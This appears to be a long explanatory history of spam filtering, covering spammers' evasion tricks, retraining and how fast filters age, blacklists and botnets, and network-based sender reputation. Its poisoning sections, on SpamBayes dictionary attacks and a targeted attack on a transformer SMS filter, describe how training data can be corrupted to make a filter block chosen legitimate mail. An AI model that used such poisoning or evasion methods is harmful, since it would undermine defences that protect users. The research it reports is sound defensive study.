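The more accurate filter was easier to defeat once the attacker could test messages, because it gave some words very large weights. Training it to use smaller weights forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek thought that sending even 100,000 test messages, let alone 60,000, was reasonable to get 10 million messages delivered.

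They considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but an attacker could copy paragraphs that contained the right words, or have a language model generate sentences around them. The filter could also give random wrong answers to mislead an attacker who was testing it, but the attacker could repeat each test and average the results.

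Lowd and Meek added good words to spam until each message got through, giving up after 100 words. The words found by the quicker procedure got 63% of previously blocked spam past naive Bayes, and the best words got 87% past it. Both lists got more than 99% past maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters with extra copies of 5,000 messages, with the good words added to the spam. On a separate 5,000 messages, the retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much spam with added words as they had blocked ordinary spam before, and often slightly more.

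The result is strong evidence that retraining can neutralize a known list of words. It is weaker evidence about a continuing contest, because the attacker in the experiment never looked for a new list after the filter changed. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of extra copies by checking performance on test data, which may have made the results look better than they should. They wrote that they assumed "(and hope!)" that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

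### Randomized copies and text in pictures

Mail providers also compared incoming messages with known spam from decoy addresses and user complaints, usually by matching hashes, which are short codes calculated from a message's content. This made it harder for a spammer to send hundreds of millions of people the same message once it had beaten the word filter. Spammers responded by adding random text so that every copy had a different hash. AOL then calculated several hashes for each message, each from a different selection of words, so that random additions were less likely to change them all. IBM adapted software for finding patterns in biological sequences to detect spam. According to Apache's notes, it caught 86% of spam in IBM's own tests, with under 0.01% false positives.

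A spammer facing both defences had to vary each message and avoid words that looked like spam. Putting the sales pitch in a picture made this easier, because the text around the picture could be random and harmless. At first, most of these messages linked to pictures on websites. Many providers blocked linked pictures, so spammers attached them instead. The attached pictures were identical across millions of copies, so providers began matching them. Spammers responded by adding random pixels or cutting each picture into pieces that the recipient's mail program reassembled.

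Image spam rose from 5% of all spam in October 2005 to 33% in January 2007, according to a manager at the security company IronPort in iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* (2007). By late 2006, random noise had made nearly every image unique and detection rates had dropped further, according to Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006).

In August 2006 SpamAssassin's developers released a tool that used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract words from pictures and check them against a list. *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) noted that recent pictures had been avoiding SpamAssassin's existing image rules, and inferred that spammers were testing their messages on the program before sending them. OCR was slow and often inaccurate, and spammers made it less accurate with odd fonts and background noise. But Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam*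 (2006) reports that one set of unusual fonts soon disappeared, presumably because recipients could not read them either. Spammers also began sending animated pictures that August.

Researchers next trained classifiers on how the images looked, without trying to read the text in them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts that image spam later declined while spammers kept developing new tricks. The security company Marshal told techpartner.news (2007) that image spam had fallen from a peak of 40% of all spam in early 2007 to 15.6% in the week ending 20 May. Better filters may have been a reason, but total spam had not fallen, which suggests that spammers had switched to other methods. Image spam later returned, and IBM (2014) recorded large waves of it in December 2013, advertising medical products. IBM remarked that the spammers of 2006 and 2007 had seemed more careful to randomize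 their pictures.

### Hotmail's feedback loop

By 2007 Hotmail was asking each of its daily volunteers to label one message they had received as spam or good mail, and the labels let Microsoft react quickly to new attacks. Ordinary complaints seldom reveal good mail lost to the filter. The patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* therefore describes a system that picks messages for labelling even if the current filter considers them spam, and delivers them to the volunteer instead of the junk folder. The next filter can then learn from the current one's false positives as well as its false negatives.

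Microsoft also replaced naive Bayes. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which both learn a weight for each word, could halve the amount of spam that got through. Both require repeatedly adjusting tens or hundreds of thousands of weights, but faster training methods let Microsoft train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour. Training a second filter only on the difficult cases could cut missed spam by a further 20% or more.

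Part of the gain over naive Bayes may have come from comparing the new methods with a crude version of it. In *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* (2007), Kołcz and Yih, both at Microsoft, found that an improved naive Bayes could match or beat logistic regression and support vector machines, especially when some of the training labels were wrong. Lowd and Meek's results also suggest that logistic regression depended more on frequent retraining than naive Bayes did, because it was easier to beat by adding good words to spam.

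Spammers had a feedback loop too, so an hour's training did not put Microsoft permanently ahead. They opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. Some kept watching those accounts during a mass mailing and changed the messages if they stopped arriving. Microsoft found that some filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week of the techniques' release. As in the earliest tests, the stored spam came from senders who had not been reacting to the new techniques. Microsoft did not publish how much of the benefit it lost in that week.

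Developers also had to discard old features. A large filter might use hundreds of thousands of features, and Sharma, Myers and Lewis of Proofpoint observed in *Continual feature selection* that an important one could become irrelevant within a few months. Removing useless features made filters faster and more accurate. SpamAssassin's volunteers were retiring old rules for similar reasons.

### Poisoning the training data

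A filter that learns from new mail also learns from whatever spammers send. In 2006, Graham-Cumming tested one way to exploit this. He set a naive Bayes filter to retrain on every message, using its own verdicts as labels, and sent it spam whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each new word slightly lowered the probabilities of all the other spam words. With 100 such messages for every real one, the catch rate fell from 99.80% to under 97%. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, and an operator could prevent the attack by deleting rare words or by not training on the filter's own verdicts. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning a filter was possible but either impractical or easy to defeat.

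Two years later, Berkeley researchers found an easier attack with a different aim. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried to make SpamBayes, a popular free filter, block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing mail may turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through. The attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim labels these messages correctly, so the attack needs no false labels.

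SpamBayes scores each word much as Graham's program did, except that it counts the messages containing the word, does not double the ham count and corrects for rare words. Suppose a word appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 ham messages. Its score is 0.09, so the word is good evidence of legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68. The attack also raises the score of every other word in those messages.

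Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages built from the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussions. When these made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. However, the attack messages were so long that an operator could easily notice them. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

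An attacker could also block one particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid, so he sends the customer spam full of the rival's company, product and employee names. They chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and sent 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of a target's words changed its classification 60% of the time.

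One proposed defence tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, checks both versions on 50 other messages, and rejects the new one if training on it causes too many extra errors. In a small trial this caught every dictionary attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It did not work against the attack aimed at a single message, because that attack affects mail that has not yet arrived. A second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training. The filter then labelled no ham as spam, but it put almost all the spam in SpamBayes's third category, "unsure".

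### When users give the wrong labels

Users can mislead a filter without meaning to. Graham-Cumming warned in 2004 that people often reported legitimate newsletters as spam because it was easier than unsubscribing. Users also disagree about whether some messages are spam. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) argues that even an optimal filter will handle these messages badly if it treats everyone alike. A simple model of each user's preferences caught up to 40% more spam.

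Several kinds of filter had achieved near-perfect results in public tests after training on perfectly accurate labels. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008), Sculley and Cormack pointed out that real users' labels are often mistaken, inconsistent or even malicious, and showed that such errors can harm or break a filter. A filter that retrains more often also learns from bad labels sooner, so more frequent updates do not always improve it.

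Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor designed a system that weighted each user's spam reports by how reliable that user's past reports had been, so that malicious reporters would have less influence and the filter could still detect new campaigns early.

Wrong labels also make it hard to tell how good a filter is. Cormack and Kolcz found that the best filters made fewer errors than users did, even when trained on those users' labels. A filter could therefore improve or gradually get worse without anyone noticing, unless someone checks the messages on which it and the users disagree.

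### Bill Gates's forecast

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, he proposed making unknown senders solve a puzzle, making their computers perform a calculation that would be too expensive for bulk mailers, or charging them if the recipient did not want the message. He thought charging would dominate in the long run, and did not expect better word filters to solve the problem. A Microsoft spokesman told Datamation more cautiously that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and become "almost an afterthought".

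In November 2004 Gates, who was receiving about four million messages a day, again said he hoped to have spam under control within two years (Virus Bulletin, *Most-spammed sees end in sight*, 2004). When the original deadline passed in January 2006, a technology chief at the email security company MX Logic told CRN that anyone could look in an inbox and see that the forecast had failed (*Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*). Kaspersky found that spam's share of email that year ranged from 44% on 4 January to 91% on 26 November.

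Microsoft's filtering researchers gave a more mixed judgement in 2007. As much as 80% of email was spam, but only a small fraction of it reached users, who found it a tolerable annoyance. This is fairly close to what the spokesman had promised. But the researchers wrote that the contest with spammers continued out of users' sight, and that spam would overwhelm inboxes without constant innovation. They still hoped to end the contest by identifying senders reliably and building filters that could learn faster than spammers adapted. They could not yet tell whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were just rotating among tricks.

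## Measuring how quickly a filter goes out of date, 2004 to 2024

By 2008 many people believed that spam-filtering methods went out of date as fast as anyone could invent them. Cormack reported this belief and also warned that some widely held views about filters lacked evidence. A few researchers had tried to collect evidence by running old filters on newer mail, new filters on older mail, or one filter on both. Their results do not all agree, partly because some researchers counted how often spammers used each trick and others counted a filter's mistakes.

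### A claim that spam changes slowly

In January 2004 Terry Sullivan told a conference at MIT that fast-changing spam was a myth. He based this claim on mail from Thomas Juntunen, who had saved all the spam he had received since late 2000. Juntunen (2004) told a mailing list for SpamBayes developers that he had run about 12,000 messages through SpamAssassin with its default rules. As Juntunen understood it, Sullivan studied only which rules the messages triggered over time, not their wording.

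Sullivan used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few composite ones that keep as much of the variation as possible. According to *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010), the analysis covered 2,500 messages, and two composites kept 86% of the information, with 70% in the first and 16% in the second. Only the second varied with time, and Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly.

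This is weak evidence that a filter will last. The sample came from one person's mail. The rules came from a release near the end of the period, so a trick the developers had missed could not show up as a change. A share of the variation also doesn't measure a share of the errors, since a spammer may need to change only one phrase to get a message past SpamAssassin.

jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a single rule through 17 months of mail. SpamAssassin's developers had been discussing how long a rule stays useful once spammers can read it. This one looked for a particular format of MIME boundary, the string of characters that separates the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of the collected spam and no legitimate mail. The rule entered the public source code in May 2004 and an official release in September. It stayed about equally effective between those dates,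 declined a little after the release, and still matched a good portion of spam in May 2005.

The developer who wrote the post suspected that many spammers used pirated bulk-mail programs that they could not update, and that they cared less about SpamAssassin than about AOL, which had far more recipients. The developer wrote the post to show that some very successful rules last, so its example is not typical. Still, the guess about AOL would help explain why spammers took a week to adapt at Hotmail but more than eight months to abandon a trick that SpamAssassin detected.

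### Tricks that die out and tricks that persist

In 2006 Pu and Webb ran one SpamAssassin release over a large public spam archive and tracked how often each rule matched each month. Borrowing terms from biology, they called a trick extinct if its use fell to zero or nearly zero, and said it co-existed with filters if spammers kept using it to the end of the period. They classed erratic or mixed patterns as complex.

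In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 spam messages that reached South African servers between July 2003 and August 2007.

| Pattern | Rules in Pu and Webb | Rules in Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Co-existing | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

Both studies found that about half the tricks died out, but the similarity may be partly accidental. Pu and Webb had not published their procedure for sorting rules into groups, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. Theirs counted a rule as extinct if its matches declined or if it hardly ever matched anything. A trick that was never common in South Africa would therefore be counted as extinct. The studies also used different releases, and fewer than half of the rules in the earlier release survived into the later one.

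Pu and Webb could see that a trick had become less common, but not when filters began to detect it. Someone had to compare the histories of the spam and the filter to find out whether detection contributed to the decline.

### Six releases of one filter, twelve years of spam

Guerra and his co-authors, at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and the Brazilian Network Information Center, ran each of six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2,223,353 messages that the archivist Bruce Guenter had collected at decoy addresses between 1998 and early 2010. They switched off all rules that consulted blacklists, because some past versions of those lists no longer existed. The results therefore show only how rules about the message itself aged, not how network signals did.

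The rules themselves changed a great deal from one release to the next.

| Release | Year | Rules | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

Over seven years and five updates, SpamAssassin's developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, leaving 180 fewer than at the start. Some removals may have had nothing to do with spammers, since developers also drop rules that match too much legitimate mail.

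To see how rules aged, Guerra and colleagues counted how many of each release's new rules an average spam message triggered. For every release except 3.3.0, which had only just come out, this count peaked around the year of release and then fell. It fell more slowly for the 2002 release than for the others.

The researchers also identified which complete release had the most rules matching each message. By this measure, every release after the first did best on spam from the year before it appeared. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

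Guerra and colleagues took this as a clear sign that spammers drop their tactics as soon as a release detects them. But part of the pattern would appear even if no spammer looked at SpamAssassin. Developers write rules from the spam they already have, so a release fits the previous year's spam best.

The archive also changed at the end of 2006. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, Wang, Irani and Pu report Guenter's explanation for a surge of spam in that year's collection. One decoy address was a wildcard, which accepts mail for any name at its domain. It attracted more and more spam, most of it duplicated elsewhere in the archive, and went out of use after 2006. If release 3.2.0 happened to suit the mail sent to that address, its share would have fallen in 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing. The drop from 65% to 30% is therefore a poor estimate of how fast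 spammers react.

The histories of individual tricks give better evidence. The table shows how common some of them were in spam before and after a SpamAssassin release began to detect them.

| Trick | Release | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly forged Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Forbidden characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
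| Drug name given as the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer named after its numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Most tricks became less common after filters began to detect them. But developers tend to write rules against a trick when it is most popular, and many tricks would decline after that anyway. Spammers began to use HTML code to disguise words less often at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin released its rules against the trick in 2004. Other filters may have started that decline, or spammers may have had another reason.

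The rules that survived are harder to explain as fashions. Forbidden characters in the subject line became briefly rarer after the 2003 release, then more common again, and declined only after 2008. Five of the ten rules that Guerra and colleagues list as examples of survival concern the greeting a sending computer gives a mail server. Spammers had moved to networks of hijacked home computers, and the odd greetings were probably a by-product. Spammers can easily reword an advertisement, but those who rent hijacked machines may have little control over the greetings, or may not care about them.

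### Old spam alongside new

Guerra and colleagues then sorted the messages by which of the six releases would have blocked them at the default threshold of 5 points. A clustering program, which groups similar items without predefined categories, found four groups. The last row below is the average of the four groups, weighted by size.

| Kind of spam | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
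|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly caught by every release | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 onwards | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught only by the 2009 release | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed by every release | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Whole archive | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

These catch rates are lower than SpamAssassin's users would have seen, because the blacklists were off. The 2005 rules missed more than half of the archive, while the 2009 rules missed about an eighth. The newest release had an advantage, since its developers had already seen most of the period's spam. The archive also contained no legitimate mail, so the test could not measure how much of the improvement came with more false positives.

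All four kinds of spam were present in every period. The researchers suggested that the first kind was "classical" spam, which contains the word "Viagra" undisguised. It still made up about 20% of spam in 2010. The second kind, which SpamAssassin had caught almost perfectly since 2007, made up nearly half. Its senders had either not noticed this or not needed to change, perhaps because enough of their recipients had a weaker filter. In 2010 the newest release did best on 60% of spam, the one before it on more than 15%, and older ones on some of the rest.

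Some spammers adopt new tricks early and others keep using old software for years, so it is misleading to think of them as one clever opponent. Guerra and colleagues warned that a filter designed to follow the newest spam may start missing the oldest, and they proposed combining old and new filters.

They saw two hints that this was already happening. The share of spam that release 3.2.0 matched best rose again in 2010, after release 3.3.0 had dropped 253 rules. The kind of spam that every release mostly missed had been common before 2002, then became rare, and was increasing slightly by 2010. Spammers may have been returning to tricks that the filter no longer checked for. However, the clustering program grouped messages by which releases caught them, not by content, so the messages missed in 2010 may have nothing else in common with those missed in 1999.

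Volunteers also seemed to add new rules only after a kind of spam had grown past roughly 10% of the total. That is a sensible use of their time, but a spammer with a small enough share of the traffic may never prompt a new rule.

### Training a filter on old mail

Counting matched rules is of little use for studying a filter that learns its own weights from a user's mail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, noted that very few researchers had measured what happens when nobody updates such a filter. They used two private mailboxes, one mainly in English and one in both French and English.

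Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on one month of mail at a time, going further and further back, and always tested it on the most recent month. If they had instead trained it once and tested it on each later month, the test mail would have changed every time, and some months may be harder to filter than others. The filter used logistic regression on overlapping strings of four characters.

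For the French mailbox, the test month contained 17,250 spam and 5,395 ham messages. With training mail from the month just before, 1-AUC was about 0.015%, and with training mail about ten months old it was about 0.025%, two thirds higher. Both values were tiny, and Cormack and his co-author considered anything below 0.1% typical of a modern filter. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.005% to 0.05% throughout, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

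The result was worse for the English mailbox, where error rose five- to tenfold over a shorter period, from 0.02% with fresh training mail to between 0.1% and 0.2% when the training mail was six or seven months old.

Replacing half of the old training mail with new mail made the filter worse. When the researchers combined old ham (legitimate mail) with new spam, the filter missed almost no spam but blocked a rapidly growing share of the ham. With new ham and old spam, it did the opposite. They concluded that the filter was "learning to recognize new messages, not spam".

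For example, suppose all the training spam arrived in December and all the training ham in June. The string "Dec" appears in 95% of the spam and 1% of the ham, so a filter that counts words treats it as strong evidence of spam. A legitimate message then arrives in December containing the word "meeting", which, as in the earlier example, occurs in 20% of ham and 1% of spam. If spam and ham are otherwise equally likely, the date makes the odds of spam 95 to 1, and "meeting" divides them by 20. That leaves odds of 4.75 to 1, so the filter calculates an 83% chance that the message is spam.

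Deleting the dates from the headers did not solve the problem, because many other features reveal when a message was sent. Deleting all the headers removed the effect but increased the error at least tenfold. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found these features by training the same filter to tell new messages from old ones, then looking at what it relied on most. The features included the version number of a mail server's software, the time-zone code for summer time, identification numbers calculated from the clock, and phrases such as "thanks for making 2006 a great year".

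Once the researchers removed these clues, mixed training mail worked well. In the English mailbox, training on old spam and new ham worked nearly as well as training on all new mail, and much better than training on all old mail. They concluded that training mail need not always be recent, and that removing a few clues about time takes much less work than labelling a new collection. They also warned against generalizing from one kind of filter and two mailboxes.

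It is risky to update only the spam half of the training data, as a company might if its new mail came from decoy addresses. In the French mailbox, when only new spam was added, the filter missed less spam but blocked more ham. Adding both new spam and new ham reduced both errors.

In the French mailbox, a filter that read only the body of each message deteriorated much more than one that read the headers, with its error rising from about 0.02% to 0.1%. The researchers suggested that spammers kept changing what their messages said but still sent them through the same sort of hijacked computers. Changes in legitimate mail also caused errors. In one run, 26 of the 60 legitimate messages that the filter blocked were newsletters from the New York Times, CBS, CNN and Fox News, to which the owner had recently subscribed.

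### A common test for filters

Most early error rates came from people testing their own filters on their own mail. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US-government-supported programme for comparing search and sorting systems, ran a spam track from 2005 to 2007 to provide a common test. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes the procedure. The organizers gave each filter messages in the order they had arrived. The filter returned a verdict and a score for each message, then received the correct answer, as if from an ideal user.

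This method measures how well a filter keeps up when it is continually retrained, not how fast it gets worse without retraining. Unlike cross-validation, it does not mix old and new mail. In the first year, the organizers used eight collections of mail (Cormack and Lynam, 2005, *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*). Participants could run their filters on the public collections themselves, and they sent the organizers copies to test on private mail.

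SpamProbe, an existing filter that the organizers ran for comparison, blocked 60 of 39,399 ham messages and missed 1,116 of 52,790 spam messages on the main public collection, according to NIST's *spamprobe*. Its 1-AUC was 0.059%. Those are good results for a filter that started untrained and had to learn as it went.

One surprise of the early tests was a method that used data compression instead of counting words. It builds one compression model from spam and another from good mail, then compresses each new message with both. If the spam model compresses the message more, the message is probably spam. Compression works on a stream of characters, so breaking up a word with HTML code or stray punctuation does not hide it.

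*TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a test from the second track in which the simulated user was less ideal and told the filter whether each message was spam only after a delay, averaging 500 to 1,000 further messages, or several days' mail. With a few exceptions, filters made more errors than when they were told at once, even though the test used stored mail, whose senders were not reacting to the filters.

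Two of the 2006 collections came from the same people as in 2005. One person's spam had increased by about half, and the other's had tripled. Cormack discarded the surplus from the first person's mailbox to make the two years comparable, which was right for comparing filters, although the owner still had to deal with that spam.

The organizers knew about misleading clues to a message's age and origin. They made the public English collection by combining legitimate mail from the web with spam from May 2006, and altered the spam's headers so that it seemed to have reached the same servers at the same time as the legitimate mail. They then searched two filters' dictionaries for signs of the alteration and removed a handful, including incorrect uses of summer time.

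The 2007 tests used a more natural collection, all 75,419 messages that one server received in three months. In the harshest version, filters received the correct answers for only the first 10,000 messages (Cormack and Lynam, 2007, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*). Twelve groups took part that year, up from nine. Lynam (2009), who had helped create the tests, argued that they had led to better filters. The best method known by then combined the results of several filters.

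### Is spam getting harder to filter?

By early 2007 the tracks had produced two findings that seem to conflict. Joshua Goodman, Gordon Cormack and David Heckerman tested old and new learning filters on old and new email and reported no material difference related to the age of the mail. But filters trained on recent spam performed much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

The findings are consistent because a learned filter has two parts that age differently: the learning method, such as the formula that turns word counts into a probability, and the weights it has learned from particular messages. An old method trained on fresh examples did about as well on new spam as it had on old spam, but weights learned from old examples did worse. An operator can therefore keep the same program for years by retraining it, but cannot rely on last month's result after retraining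 stops.

The findings also bear on whether spam was getting harder to filter or spammers were only rotating among tricks, a question Goodman and his co-authors had left open. If spam were getting steadily harder to filter, old methods should have done worse on the newer mail even after retraining. They did not, which favours rotation. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only a few years and the spammers in the stored mail had not been trying to beat the filters under test.

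If spammers rotated through a fixed set of tricks, an operator who kept old examples could eventually train a filter on all of them and stop retraining. But old examples will never be enough if spammers keep inventing new tricks.

The later history of Guenter's archive shows some old patterns returning and some new ones appearing. Wang and his co-authors studied 5.1 million of its messages from 1998 to 2013. The share of spam with HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, and links also rose and fell several times. Business news was the most common topic until 2004. After that the leading topic changed more often, and "free product" spam took the lead twice. The last topic to take the lead was account information, which included fake notices from social networks, many of which hardly existed when the archive began.

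Wang and colleagues did not test any filters, and the archive does not represent everyone's mail. Fewer than 5% of its messages in any period had image attachments, although image spam was an established way to evade filters by early 2007.

Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a separate filter on each year of the same archive from 2000 to 2016 and tested each one on the other years. The filter from 2000 rapidly lost accuracy on spam sent after 2001, then levelled off. The filters from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed quite accurate across the whole period. A filter trained on samples from every year did better than any of them.

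Some of this result has simpler explanations than spam settling down by 2005. The archive held little spam from 2000, so the first filter had few examples to learn from. A more serious problem is that the legitimate mail was the same in every year. It came from employees of the energy company Enron, mostly in 2000 and 2001. This is an extreme form of the problem that Martins da Cruz and Cormack had described. The strongest signs of spam in 2015 and 2016 included "ru", from Russian web addresses, and "shift_jis", a way of encoding Japanese text. A filter that learned to treat anything unlike Enron's office mail as spam would do well on spam from almost any year, but it would be useless to someone who receives legitimate mail in Japanese. Bhuthegowda acknowledged that using Enron's mail might explain why encodings were so important.

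The training data for the filter trained on every year included examples from the years on which it was tested. Its success shows that one filter can recognize many years of tricks at once. Before giving up retraining, an operator would need to know whether such a filter could catch the next year's spam, which this result does not show.

### Text messages, 2012 to 2023

Researchers on text-message spam had a longer gap to measure, because most of them had trained on the same small public collection from 2012, which contains 747 spam messages in English and 4,827 legitimate ones. In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether filters built on it still worked. They searched Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo for screenshots of spam posted by people who had received it, and extracted 76,577 different messages from January 2018 to September 2023.

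A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, was trained on the 2012 collection. It caught 99.03% of the spam in its initial test but less than 80% of the spam from 2018 to 2023.

Time alone may not account for all of this. The later messages had reached people's phones and annoyed them enough to complain in public. Many were also not in English: only 35% of those from Twitter were, and nearly 96% of those from Weibo were in Chinese. Still, the result is a reason for caution about published accuracy figures. A researcher who tested only on the 2012 collection would have kept reporting about 99% accuracy while the filter became much less useful.

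Collecting spam from public complaints makes retraining easier, but it also lets attackers add to the training data. Li and colleagues tested a poisoning attack in which the attacker reports fake spam containing a chosen pattern, such as one found in a well-known organization's messages. With 1% of the spam examples poisoned, the retrained filter blocked up to 54% of legitimate messages with that pattern. Its overall accuracy fell by only 1.58%, so an operator watching that figure might not notice the attack. General attempts to spoil the training data did much less harm, lowering the catch rate by at most 1.6 percentage points when attackers supplied under 5% of the data.

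A new filter trained on the old and new collections together caught 99.53% of spam, and 99.28% of the messages it blocked were spam. Retraining seems to have fully restored performance, though some of that success may come from telling recent messages from old ones, because the Twitter and Weibo data contained only spam and the legitimate messages came from collections made in 2012 and 2015.

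## Defences that do not depend on reading the message, 2003 to 2026

A spammer can reword an advertisement for free, so a filter that reads the wording has to keep learning new versions. Other defences check which computer is sending the message or whether the sender controls the address it displays, or they target the servers and bank accounts that spammers need. Replacing any of these takes time or money. These defences may therefore have contributed as much as retraining on content to the relief that email users felt by 2007.

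### Blacklists and botnets

A sender can forge most of a message, but the computer that connects to a mail server has to reveal its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. Blacklist operators such as Spamhaus collect addresses that have sent spam and publish them in lists that a mail server can check within moments. If the connecting address is listed, the server can refuse the message without receiving its text.

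Many mail servers were once open relays, which passed on mail for anybody, and spammers used them to hide where they were. According to Ramachandran and Feamster's *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, blacklists had nearly ended this practice by about 2006.

Spammers moved to botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one controller. Specialists infected the machines and rented them out, in one case for $3 a month each. Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain that had no users and collected the 10 million spam messages sent to it between August 2004 and January 2006. About 85% of the sending addresses sent fewer than ten messages in that time. Among computers known to belong to one botnet, roughly three quarters were active only once, for under two minutes. An organization that blocks such an address after its first message gains little unless it shares the address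 with others.

Blacklist operators did share it, and about 80% of the spam came from addresses that were already on at least one of eight blacklists when the message arrived. Some spammers used a rarer technique. They briefly announced to the internet's routers that a block of addresses, often stolen, belonged to them, then sent their spam and withdrew the claim. The lists did worse here, missing half the addresses used this way. The 80% figure also somewhat overstates how useful the lists were, because an operator who consulted all eight would get the false positives of all eight, and those can't be measured from mail sent to a decoy domain.

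### Learned sender reputation

In *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (2009), Hao, Syed and colleagues described the weaknesses of blacklists. About one in ten of the addresses sending spam on a given day had not appeared before, and as much as 20% of the spam reaching decoy accounts came from addresses on no list. Operators sometimes listed legitimate servers by mistake, and maintaining the lists took a lot of manual work.

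The SNARE classifier classified senders by how they sent mail. It used 13 features, and a server can compute several of them from the first packet it receives. One was the distance between sender and receiver, since 90% of clearly legitimate messages travelled about 2,500 miles or less and spam tended to come from farther away. Another was how close the sender's IP address was to those of other computers sending mail. Hijacked home computers often have many such neighbours, while a company's mail server usually has few. The sender's local time and network also helped.

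SNARE caught about 70% of spam with a false positive rate of 0.2%, or 0.14% after the researchers exempted the networks it most often misclassified. That was roughly as good as a blacklist, without a list to maintain by hand. But the data covered only 14 days in 2007, too short to show how the classifier's performance would change over time. The labels came from the security company McAfee's existing reputation system, so the test mainly showed that a lightweight classifier could reproduce the verdicts of a more resource-intensive one.

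### Two years of mail at one institute

Ouyang, Ray and colleagues reported a much longer test in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Email Spam Detection Through Network Characteristics*. It covered over 1.4 million messages that reached the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, drawn from one week of each month between May 2009 and April 2011. The institute's server first refused connections from blacklisted addresses. A learned filter then examined network signals much like SNARE's, and a content filter would handle the rest.

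Because nobody could label that much private mail by hand, the researchers ran four content filters and labelled a message as spam if any one of them flagged it. A manual check of a sample suggested that about 0.8% of these labels were wrong.

The results changed abruptly in the late summer of 2010. The table shows this change with the network filter set to block 0.2% of legitimate mail. The last row is calculated from the others.

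| | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in the sample week | 149,000 | 146,000 | 86,000 | 81,000 |
| Share the blacklist caught | 80% | 67% | 47% | 48% |
| Share of the remainder the network filter caught | 7.0% | 2.0% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| Share the two caught together | 81.9% | 67.9% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Spam left for the content filter | 27,000 | 47,000 | 13,000 | 12,000 |

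Apart from the dip in August, the network filter made up for the blacklist's decline. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the police and others had shut down the control servers of several botnets, which moved the main sources of spam from the United States to Europe and Asia. Germany's share of the spam that got past the blacklist rose from 16% in July to 74% in September. The network filter could then catch most of that spam by testing for senders between 5,730 and 5,880 miles away. This worked because the institute received little legitimate mail from that distance, so the same rule would be useless to a company with German customers.

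Much of this recovery came from retraining. The researchers trained a new network filter on each month's mail and tested it on other messages from the same month, so the September filter had already been trained on September's German spam. Part of the jump also depended on their decision to treat a false positive as 175 times as bad as a false negative during training. With a ratio of 100, the July filter would have caught 26% of the remaining spam instead of 7%, at the same false positive rate.

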